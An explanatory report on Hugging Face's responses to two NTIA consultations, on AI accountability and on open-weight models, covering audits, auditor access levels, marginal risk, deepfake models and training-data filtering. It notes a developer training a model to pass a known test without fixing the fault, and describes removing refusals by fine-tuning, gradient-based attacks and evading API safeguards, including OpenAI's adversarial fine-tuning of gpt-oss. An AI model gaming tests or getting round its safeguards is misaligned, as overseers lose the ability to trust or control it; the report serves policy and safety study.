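# Hugging Face's responses to the NTIA on AI accountability and open-weight models

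## What did the NTIA ask, and what did Hugging Face publish in reply?

Hugging Face is a French-American company that runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. People can download, test and adapt the models that developers upload there. The company answered two public consultations, in June 2023 and March 2024, by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The first was about accountability, meaning how outsiders can check that an AI system does what its developer claims, and what should happen when it does not. The second was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whether the government should restrict them.

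### NTIA and the 2023 request

The NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and information policy and does not regulate AI models. Most of its programmes concern broadband access and the use of the radio spectrum (NTIA, 2023). Each of the two consultations ended in a report with recommendations that the president, Congress and other agencies could act on or ignore.

US agencies usually collect outside views through a request for comment before writing such a report. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with background, a list of questions and a deadline. Anyone may respond, from a trade association to a private citizen, and respondents can skip questions. The agency then posts the responses on a public website, generally unchanged. A submission is therefore public advocacy, and its weight depends on its reasoning and evidence.

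NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, published on 13 April 2023 with a deadline of 12 June, contained 34 questions, most of them about audits, assessments and certifications. As NTIA uses the terms, an assessment is often a company's internal review of its own system, while an audit is often an outside check against accepted benchmarks. NTIA's model was financial auditing. Investors trust a company's accounts partly because an auditor has examined them, and something similar might let the public trust an AI system. The agency asked what such checks are for, at what stages between data collection and finished product they should happen, what records developers should keep, what hinders independent auditors, who should pay, and whether the government should require any of this.

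NTIA received roughly 1,447 comments. Its subsequent report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), attributed about 1,250 of them to individuals writing for themselves and about 175 to organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Companies and trade associations, including Hugging Face, supplied some 48% of the institutional comments, or roughly 85. Advocacy groups supplied 37% and research organisations 15%.

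### How developers release models

The 2024 request depends on the differences between the ways a developer can let other people use a model.

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine its output for a given input. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model behaves roughly as the developer wants. Training is the expensive part, and anyone who obtains the finished weights can skip it and run the model on suitable hardware.

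With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers. The public may use the model through a web application such as ChatGPT. Other companies' software may use it through an application programming interface (API), which accepts queries over the internet and returns the model's answers. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API. Because every query passes through the provider's machines, the provider can monitor use, block an account or cap the number of outputs. In its 2023 response, Hugging Face gave such a cap as an example of a safeguard, since it makes disinformation harder to mass-produce. Some APIs also let customers adapt a model without giving them the weights.

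The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. In its 2024 response, Hugging Face cited two language models from 2022: BLOOM, from the BigScience research project that the company helped to organise, and Meta's OPT. A developer who uses a sharing platform can still attach conditions, such as gating, which requires people to request access before they can download the files. Developers can also release models without a platform. Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok model as a torrent, a method in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no central site can later add a warning or take the file down.

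Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, which is called local hosting. A hospital could use a model this way without sending patient data to anyone else. Local hosting also prevents the developer from seeing whether a user is breaking the licence. "Open-weight" refers only to the weights, so the developer may keep the training data and code private. Hugging Face therefore urged NTIA to also consider a model's datasets and its training and deployment methods when judging how open it is.

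Having the weights also makes it possible to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of new data. Hugging Face noted in 2023 that newer techniques reduce the cost of fine-tuning to a fraction of the cost of the original training. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model to create Alpaca, which follows instructions. But if a developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests, someone with the weights may be able to train the refusals away. NTIA (2024) named this as a risk when it launched its second request.

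### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 request

The second request came from Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. In section 4.6, he gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public through NTIA and report on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. He wanted views on people who fine-tune these models or remove their safeguards, on the benefits to innovation and safety research, and on possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures.

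Under the order, a dual-use foundation model is one that:

- is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of the data itself, without human labels);
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, which for practical purposes means weights;
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

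The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in many targets, and evading human control through deception.

The definition in Biden's order covered models even if they had safeguards, which makes sense if users can remove them. It excluded small models, such as one with two billion parameters, regardless of how much damage people did with them. Hugging Face argued that the models that worried it most were well below the proposed thresholds. However, NTIA said it was also interested in models beyond the order's scope.

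Biden's order also required companies to report to the government on the training, security and testing of their largest models. The interim threshold for this duty was 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Neither figure was part of the definition of a dual-use foundation model, although NTIA did ask whether training compute was a useful long-term yardstick.

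None of this is in force today, because President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, invites developers to voluntarily let the government examine certain advanced models, selected by their cyber capabilities, for up to 30 days before wider release.

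NTIA announced its consultation on 21 February 2024 and published the questions in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Comments closed on 27 March. That same day, the agency issued its accountability report, which left open-weight models to the consultation.

The NTIA asked nine numbered questions, most with several parts. It asked how to define "open" and "widely available", and how long an open model usually takes to match a closed one. It also asked about the risks of open models, including how they compare with those of closed models and of ordinary software and information sources, and about the benefits for competition, research, safety and civil rights. Other questions covered the release of training data and code, technical safeguards, licences, the role of government, and whether there is any way to regain control of weights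 already public.

In question 7e, NTIA asked what role hosting services, "e.g. HuggingFace, GitHub", should play in making dual-use models more or less available, whether they should host models that fail to meet certain safety standards, and who should set those standards. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, also responded, welcoming the consultation as a way to gather evidence on whether any policy measures might be needed (GitHub, 2024).

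NTIA's official count (2024) is 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362 and doesn't explain the difference. Either way, NTIA received less than a third as many comments as it did for its 2023 request. In July 2024, NTIA concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restricting weights.

### The documents Hugging Face published

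Two documents cover Hugging Face's 2023 response. The shorter, a blog post titled *AI Policy @🤗*, gives the submission date as 12 June, the last day for comments. It recommends that accountability cover every stage of development, combine internal duties with outside access, and draw on as many kinds of contributor as possible. In the post, the company also says that its mission to "democratize good machine learning" means making AI systems easier to build and use, and easier for outsiders to question and criticise.

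The longer 2023 document is the submission itself, a PDF signed by Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman. They answered 14 of NTIA's 34 questions and said they had no specific, actionable feedback on the rest. Later that year, the company listed Solaiman as its head of global policy. NTIA's 2024 request cited her paper on the range of options between fully closed and fully open release, along with a Hugging Face blog post on licences that forbid harmful uses.

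Hugging Face's 2024 response is a single 20-page PDF in the company's "policy-docs" collection. The collection's index dates it to March 2024, but the PDF itself has no date or named authors. Hugging Face does not appear to have published an accompanying blog post, so the PDF is the source for what the company argued. It is laid out like a completed questionnaire, with short answers under NTIA's own numbering, often a sentence or two per point, and 156 footnotes. In places, more of the argument is in the footnotes than in the text, and readers have to consult the cited work for the evidence behind a claim.

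Hugging Face skipped questions 3d, 6, 8c and 9. Some of these gaps matter little. Question 9 invited any other comments, and the answers on benefits cover part of question 6, on legal and business effects. The missing answer to 3d is more noticeable, because NTIA used that question to ask how the spread of open-weight models might serve or harm US national security and human rights abroad. Hugging Face discussed state actors in its answers on risk but gave no general view on whether American open models help or hurt the United States against its rivals.

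### What Hugging Face had at stake

Hugging Face had a business interest in how models were regulated, because its platform exists so that people can share them. A rule against publishing the weights of large models would have removed some of the most prominent ones from the platform. Requiring hosting services to check models before listing them would have brought new costs and perhaps legal liability. This is an inference from the company's business, since both PDFs open with the same paragraph about a "community-oriented company", which leaves out how the company earns its money.

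Some of Hugging Face's advice also fits its own products rather closely. The company recommended better documentation of models and datasets, and its platform already provides standard pages for both. It recommended gating as a middle way between open and closed release, and it offers gated repositories. Its favourite examples of responsible development, BigScience and the code-model project BigCode, are projects it helped to organise. A company may well build the tools it believes in and then recommend them, so this overlap does not make the advice wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain.

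The same position gave Hugging Face experience that few other commenters had in deciding what to do about actual uploads. In its 2024 response, it described limiting the use of GPT4chan, a language model trained on posts from the forum 4chan and prone to producing harassing text. The company had also acted against models built to imitate a person's voice or likeness without consent. It requires documentation for anything downloaded more than 10,000 times, and its content rules forbid models meant to cause harm.

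These practices made up most of its reply to question 7e. On whether platforms should refuse models that fall short of a safety standard, the company said only that "use and utility are contextual". It did not say there who should write the standard, though elsewhere in the response it proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce Department agency, set metrics and standards for AI. It also gave no figures on how many models it had removed or restricted, how quickly it acted, or how often the same files reappeared elsewhere. Those figures would have been useful to NTIA, and Hugging Face was one of the few organisations that could have supplied them.

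## Why did Hugging Face want outsiders to have access to models and their documentation?

Hugging Face's case for outside access started from a change in how AI tests are used. In its 2023 response, the company described machine learning as an academic discipline turning into a product race in a market worth billions of dollars. The tests had not kept up with that change. Researchers built most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare methods in the open, but a company that advertises a benchmark score is using it as evidence that its product works.

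Hugging Face called the result an "accountability gap". A high score doesn't show that a model suits a particular job, and bias tests are often too abstract to predict harm in, say, a hiring tool. Companies were also moving to private testing that nobody else could repeat, which makes data contamination harder to catch. Contamination happens when test questions turn up in the training data, so a model can score well by recalling the answers. A product can also shift work onto people who never chose to use it. Hugging Face gave the example of teachers, who had extra work once their students had access to chatbots.

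Outside access would help people catch contamination or a false claim, but it would not make an abstract bias test useful. Hugging Face acknowledged large gaps in the methods for measuring social effects.

### The 2023 proposals

The company's blog post made three recommendations based on this diagnosis. Hugging Face wanted accountability to cover every stage of development because checking only deployment encourages superficial compliance and leaves deeper faults in place until they do serious harm. It wanted developers to have internal duties and outsiders to have access because writing documentation makes developers think through their choices, but someone else has to verify what they write. And it wanted researchers, advocacy groups and journalists to take part because no single organisation could understand all the technology's effects.

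In its longer response, Hugging Face distinguished between internal and external audits. A company's own staff can watch a system for months and notice when its performance drifts. Outsiders, it said, should step in when they suspect harm or to check the developer's documentation. Hugging Face cited *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru found this from the programs' answers, without access to their inner workings.

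Hugging Face proposed assessing a dataset or model at three points: when its developers release it, when someone builds it into a system or reuses it elsewhere, and when someone deploys that system. It illustrated the second point with a content moderation dataset, and the same example can illustrate all three. Suppose a university group publishes a collection of online comments with a dataset card that gives the comments' dates and sources, explains how the group processed them, and lists the uses it considers unsuitable.

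A company then trains a moderation model on the comments. Assessors now need to test what sentiment the comments attach to marginalised groups. If most comments containing the word "Muslim" are hostile, the model may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. When a forum for Muslim teenagers later installs the system, the assessors then need to measure how many of its members' harmless posts the system removes. They add their results to the dataset's documentation each time, so the next company to consider using the dataset would learn of the problem.

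That last step is the weak one, because the company would be publishing evidence against its own product and Hugging Face did not say who would make it do so.

Hugging Face also proposed a central repository of audits, which would at least make external findings public. Each record would include what the auditor examined and the methods and tools they used. Auditors could then avoid retesting shared components, and advocacy groups could explain the results to the people affected.

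Hugging Face also wanted companies to mark every version change in the models they deploy. AI outputs vary from one run to the next, so a reported harm can be hard to reproduce. Developers can also patch the reported case without fixing its cause. Ideally, users could go back to an earlier version to investigate.

Hugging Face wrote that trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements "cannot override" an external auditor's need for technical details. It also opposed the commercial deployment of any model that nobody had evaluated for performance and risk. But it accepted that developers might show some sensitive material only to researchers or accredited auditors. It was wary of formal certification because large companies can absorb the legal costs far more easily than universities or small firms. Universities and small firms share models on Hugging Face's platform, so this advice also suited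 its business.

### Four reasons for open weights

In 2024, the company extended the argument from documents to weights. Hugging Face gave four reasons why evaluators need open-weight models.

Some tests are impossible without the weights. To measure how much energy a model uses, a researcher has to run it on hardware that they control. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) did this for a wide range of models, recording the energy each needed for 1,000 queries. On many tasks, general-purpose generative models used orders of magnitude more energy than models built for a single task, even after the researchers accounted for model size. Hugging Face said that tests for memorised training data, covert bias and contamination also require the weights, though some of these need only the probabilities that a model assigns to possible outputs, which an API provider can choose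 to supply.

Access to weights also makes it cheaper to develop a test, since researchers try many variations before settling on one. Hugging Face cited its own experience with *Stable Bias* (2023), by Luccioni, Akiki, Mitchell and Jernite. They asked image generators for pictures of people of different genders and ethnicities, then compared these with the pictures the same systems produced for different professions. Two versions of the open-weight Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's closed DALL-E 2 all under-represented marginalised groups, to varying degrees. Open models were useful for developing the method, but the researchers could apply it to a closed model through ordinary queries.

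The third reason was that developers have different incentives from the public, and may play down a model's faults without meaning to. Hugging Face cited, among other works, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned OpenAI's published test results for GPT-4. They described a test using easy programming problems from the website Codeforces, in which GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. This suggests that it had memorised the older solutions. The result is good evidence for independent testing but weaker evidence for open weights, because again the testers only had to ask the model questions.

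Finally, a provider can change the model behind an API at any time, or have software rewrite users' prompts before the model receives them, and outside testers may not know. To show how much such details matter, Hugging Face cited its own investigation, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023). Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model had scored about 49% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in one testing program and about 64% in two others. The programs worded the prompts differently and used different methods to determine the model's answer. The investigators could rule out a change in the model because the weights were the same each time, which they could not have done with an API whose provider doesn't disclose model versions.

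Hugging Face therefore concluded that evaluators need open-weight models "substantially similar" to the ones in commercial products. The similarity matters because the more a closed product differs from the nearest open model, the less a test of the open model reveals about the product. The four reasons do not all lead to the same remedy. The energy study needed the weights themselves, but providers could largely solve the problem of silent changes by marking their versions and keeping old ones available, as Hugging Face had proposed a year earlier.

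### What access does an auditor need?

Hugging Face referred NTIA to a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, on which tests need which access. The paper distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities. With white-box access, the auditor has the whole model, including the weights, and can fine-tune it. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any process on the model but not copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code and the results of the developer's own tests.

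| Test or task | Access needed, according to Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Running a set of test questions; searching by hand for harmful outputs | Black-box |
| Attacks guided by the model's output probabilities | Grey-box |
| Attacks that use gradients (how the output shifts with small changes to the input) | De facto white-box |
| Studying the model's internal mechanisms | De facto white-box |
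| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden harmful abilities | De facto white-box |
| Examining training data, methods or source code | Outside-the-box |
| Copying the weights | White-box |

The paper supports Hugging Face's central complaint. Casper and colleagues argued that queries alone are a poor way to find rare failures, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Yet based on what was public in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had worked mainly with black-box access.

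The same paper also gives reason to doubt that open weights are enough. An auditor with only the weights cannot examine the training data. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), NTIA's report on its first consultation, compares what several developers had disclosed. For LLaMA, Meta broke down the training data by source, with 67% from the web collection CCNet and 4.5% from GitHub. For its successor, Llama 2, Meta described only a new mix of publicly available data, so people could download the weights without knowing what data the model was trained on.

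Hugging Face told the NTIA that studying datasets is often the most practical way to understand a model's abilities and limits, and that access to them helps researchers investigate memorisation, hateful content and sexual imagery. It did not insist on publishing every dataset in full. BigScience, for example, built a tool for searching its training corpus for particular text.

The other difficulty is that auditors can do almost everything in the table without a public release. De facto white-box access lets them attack a closed model, examine its internals and fine-tune it while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues proposed protecting the developer's secrets with specialised APIs, secure research sites and legal agreements. Hugging Face described a version of this, in which researchers work on a model inside an isolated virtual machine. It objected that such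 environments need a lot of computing power and staff time, and preferred gated repositories as more convenient. Gating does not keep the weights with the developer, though, because an approved researcher receives a copy and could pass it on.

The better argument for public weights is that anyone can test the model without asking permission. The developer of a closed model chooses which auditors to admit and on what terms, and it may prefer those who cause the least trouble. Public access matters most for researchers without connections or large budgets, and for work that the developer would rather not see. A law that gave accredited auditors a right of access would weaken the argument, but it would still leave out everyone without accreditation.

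Even with good access to an open model, auditors still need to test the product that people use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access to a system is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about that system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's chatbot discriminates has to query that chatbot. Open weights are therefore more useful for developing tests and for research that needs nobody's consent than for auditing a closed product.

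### What NTIA recommended in March 2024

NTIA agreed with much of the 2023 response. Goodman, the report's principal author, described accountability as a chain. Developers disclose information, evaluators use it to examine the system, and then regulators, courts or customers impose consequences, since disclosure achieves little if nobody acts on it.

Five of the report's eight recommendations bear on Hugging Face's proposals:

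- Federal agencies should help to standardise what developers disclose about training data, performance, limitations and testing, for example in model cards or "nutrition labels".
- They should also write guidelines for audits and auditors.
- The government should pay for some of what evaluators lack, including test datasets and computing power, and support suitable access to AI systems.
- Agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk systems as needed, in some cases before release.
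- The government should keep registries of high-risk AI deployments, harmful incidents and audits.

Hugging Face and NTIA differed most clearly over secrecy. Hugging Face had put an auditor's needs above trade secrets, while NTIA made access subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security. Goodman also said the level of access should depend on what a researcher is trying to find out. Checking whether a system's decisions discriminate unlawfully may require only its inputs and outputs, but testing how criminals could misuse an advanced language model may require much more. Hugging Face had seen a broader purpose for access, which would also let people criticise a developer's choices before any harm occurred.

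Goodman cited Hugging Face's comment in at least four footnotes, all on documentation. They cover the various names for dataset descriptions, the developers who publish such documents voluntarily, the documents' role in accountability, and their intended readers. She credited another commenter, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, for the idea of a public registry of audits. Several of the footnotes that mention Hugging Face also list companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they are evidence of wide agreement rather than any special influence. Perhaps the best example in favor of the company's approach was BLOOMZ, a language model from the BigScience project. Goodman contrasted its detailed dataset card with the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI withheld even the model's size.

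NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said that a strong auditing system would take "years" to build, according to Communications Daily's *NTIA’s Davidson Seeks Federal Audits of ‘High-Risk’ AI Systems* (2024). Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation opposed such a system in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), arguing that American businesses should hire more AI engineers, not more auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster. Hugging Face had claimed the opposite, that accountability rules would speed up development if small organisations had help with compliance, but neither side offered figures.

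### Disclosure since the report

Voluntary disclosure has had a mixed record since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though this may be partly because the index added new questions and companies. Developers were especially secretive about training data, one of the things Hugging Face most wanted them to document. Commercial pressure alone can't explain the secrecy, since IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

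Lawmakers now require some disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork but not from this summary, which makes sense because the weights reveal little about the training data. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets since January 2026.

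Access for outside testers has received less legal support. California's SB 53, which took effect at the same time, requires the largest developers to report how much third parties took part in assessing catastrophic risks from their new models, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

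## When do open weights add risk, according to Hugging Face, and does the argument hold?

Hugging Face accepted that people misuse open-weight models. In its 2024 response, it argued that the risks are mostly like those of other software, and that policy should target harmful uses whether or not a model's weights are public. This argument depends on how much risk open weights add to what was already possible, which researchers call marginal risk. If someone uses an open model for something they could have done just as easily with a closed model or a search engine, restricting the weights would prevent little harm.

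### How to measure marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed assessing it in six steps, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. Yacine Jernite, who co-signed Hugging Face's 2023 response, was one of the 25 authors. One of their worked examples was the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

1. Name the threat and the attackers. They range from lone hackers to groups with state backing.
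2. Establish how large the risk is without open models. Attackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models existed.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, scan their own software and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, the researchers knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded in using open models this way. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a provider can't easily tell an attacker's search for flaws from a defender's.
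5. Consider how easily people could defend against any added risk. Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. The researchers assumed that defenders would invest in these tools, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low in this case but considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made without their consent. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. On their own, those six studies don't show that open weights add risk, though that doesn't make them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the framework has gaps too. It gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has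 thought of yet.

Hugging Face cited this work in a footnote to support the point that AI systems should be compared with non-AI ones. It used the term "marginal risk" only once, in a remark about voice cloning. It offered its own, shorter test for security threats.

### Hugging Face's six conditions

Hugging Face's answer to question 2d sets out the test in two short lists. The first gives three conditions under which any model increases risk, and the second gives three more that can make open weights riskier than an API. Hugging Face did not apply the whole test to any case. The table below applies it to NCII and to phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money.

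| Condition | NCII | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Any model: it creates a new kind of attack | Partly. Faked photographs are old, but a fine-tuned model lets unskilled people make unlimited images of one person | No |
| Any model: it makes attacks cheaper | Yes | Probably, especially for personalised messages |
| Any model: the attacker could not build a tailored model | Yes, for most individuals | Yes, for most criminals |
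| Open weights: the misuse needs fine-tuning that the API does not offer | Yes, to depict a particular person reliably | No. An ordinary model can write a convincing email |
| Open weights: software can easily recognise the harmful output | Mostly. It can detect nudity but not a lack of consent | No. A good phishing email reads like a real one |
| Open weights: the API's safeguards resist simple evasion | Not reliably in early 2024 | Of little relevance, because the request can look innocent |

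The last two conditions are about how well closed models work, because a closed model is only safer if its provider can recognise misuse and stop it. If the provider can't, a criminal can do the same damage through the API, and publishing the weights adds little risk. Open weights therefore become riskier by comparison as the safeguards on closed models improve, so Hugging Face's argument was strongest when those safeguards were weak.

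The phishing result fits what Kapoor and colleagues found. Email services and operating systems already filter suspicious messages, and the filters work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is a harder case because Hugging Face didn't make clear whether all the conditions have to hold. If they do, NCII would not have met them in 2024, because people were getting past the safeguards on hosted image generators. Hugging Face's footnote on evasion cites a news report about Microsoft and fake nude images of Taylor Swift. Yet the company also wrote that openness makes a particular difference to NCII. The conditions make more sense as factors that raise the risk by degrees than as a checklist.

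The test also makes closed models look less protective than they are, because it leaves out monitoring and usage limits, which Hugging Face listed among the advantages of APIs elsewhere in its response. A phishing email may look harmless on its own, but a provider can notice that one account has requested 5,000 of them and block the account.

### Which harms worried Hugging Face most?

Hugging Face ranked non-consensual intimate images and video (NCII) as the most serious and pressing risk from new models. It based this on how new the misuse is, how easily it scales, how much openness contributes and how severe the harm is. It was less sure that open weights make voice cloning worse, since hosted services can do the same damage. It cited ElevenLabs, which banned an account blamed for a fake recording of President Biden. It did not rank biological weapons or cyberattacks.

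Hugging Face added that the most worrying models were far below the proposed size thresholds and that an organisation with moderate resources could train them from scratch. This seems to conflict with the condition that attackers can't build a tailored model themselves. The two are compatible only if the typical attacker is an individual with few resources, as is often the case with NCII.

Later evidence supports the choice of NCII. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models fine-tuned to depict identifiable people. On Civitai, a platform popular with makers of AI images, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of 2,083 such models that the researchers labelled by hand, 96%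 depicted women. Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs and a consumer-grade computer.

These figures don't show how much NCII people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves and judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for. The researchers also could not measure how many fakes people would have made without open models. Still, closed image generators usually filter their output, while someone running a model at home can leave the filter off. It is hard to see how this many people could have obtained custom models of chosen individuals without published weights for the underlying image generators.

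### What can a platform do?

Hugging Face compared models built for harassment or non-consensual intimate imagery to malware, and said that platforms should moderate them under their content rules. Its own rules forbid sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and any content published without the consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues nevertheless found 197 deepfake models among the 5,158 they examined on Hugging Face in December 2024 (about 4%), and 1,884 among 10,191 on Civitai (about 18%). The comparison is rough because they used different cut-offs for the two sites, but Hugging Face clearly had the smaller problem. The researchers concluded that Hugging Face's enforcement may be largely reactive, relying on people to report models.

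Platforms can enforce their rules better when they look for violations themselves. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to make photorealistic images of children. The researchers suggested that platforms require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person, and ban repeat offenders. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models.

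There are also relatively few platforms to persuade, so a rule they enforce is more practical than one aimed at millions of users. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a supply chain for open video models with tens of developers, tens of distribution platforms, thousands of people who modify the models and millions of users.

Hugging Face's requirement to document anything with over 10,000 downloads would do little to prevent sexual deepfakes. The "Celebrity" models on Civitai averaged about 430 downloads each, so a similar rule there would have missed nearly all of them. Documentation helps honest users choose a suitable model, but someone can make fake nudes of a classmate without it.

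Gating suits models with a small, identifiable group of legitimate users. Hugging Face gave the example of StarPII, a model that finds personal data in text so that developers can remove it. Gating is less effective when many people want the model. Meta initially limited its first LLaMA model to approved applicants, and Kapoor and colleagues cited that release as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

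The main objection to these measures is that they come too late for copies already downloaded. A platform can stop new downloads, but Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that existing copies "cannot be revoked" and that users can pass them on directly. Hugging Face replied, in effect, that withdrawing a closed model is not easy either. Its provider can delete it, but may be reluctant to if it is part of a profitable product. A sharing platform can add a warning, restrict access, steer users to a safer version or remove the files, which "drastically" reduces availability. The company admitted that torrents are an exception.

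How well this answers the objection depends on how many attackers it takes to do serious harm. Much NCII comes from large numbers of people with little technical skill, and many would give up if they couldn't find a ready-made model. Removing such models would prevent a lot of abuse even if some copies survived. With a biological weapon, one capable group with one copy of a model could do serious harm, so removal would offer almost no protection.

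Removal also leaves general-purpose image generators in circulation, so a determined user can make another deepfake model. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to stop those generators from spreading, many of which run on a phone or laptop, but they thought a crackdown on models tailored for NCII was feasible and justified.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

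If a developer removes dangerous material before training, every copy of the model has that protection. Hugging Face recommended this approach and pointed to StarCoder 2, a code model whose developers had removed known malware from its training data. In 2024 the company had little evidence of how well this worked against people who deliberately fine-tune a model for harm.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the full dataset. For others, they first filtered out biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. Software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded everything flagged, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training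 stage. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed topics. On the harder form of the test, in which a model could not compare the possible answers side by side, they scored at about chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on the removed topics. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times more than safeguards added after training. In earlier studies, researchers had usually undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

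But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or combined, withstood every attack. The models they studied were also small, and the test measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

Partial filtering may achieve much less. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so half of the relevant text is evidently enough for a model to learn from.

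Filtering is also likely to be less useful against NCII, the harm that Hugging Face put first. Removing sexual images from the training data should make such images harder to produce, but the user supplies the photographs of the victim, so the developer can't filter those out.

### Have closed models become harder to misuse?

The condition that closed models have robust safeguards was the least likely to hold in 2024. Hugging Face cited research in which the same attacks worked on both open and closed models. If the safeguards on closed models were that fragile, open models could not add much risk by lacking them.

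Closed providers have since strengthened their protections in some areas. O'Brien and colleagues noted that in 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protocols for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT Agent. These decisions don't prove that the protections work, but if they work even moderately well, an equally capable open model is riskier by Hugging Face's own test.

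OpenAI investigated what that would mean for gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and computing worth millions of dollars. They confirmed that such an attacker could remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests without making it less capable, so they did not count refusals as a safeguard.

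Even after this treatment, the model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach that level either. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already publicly available.

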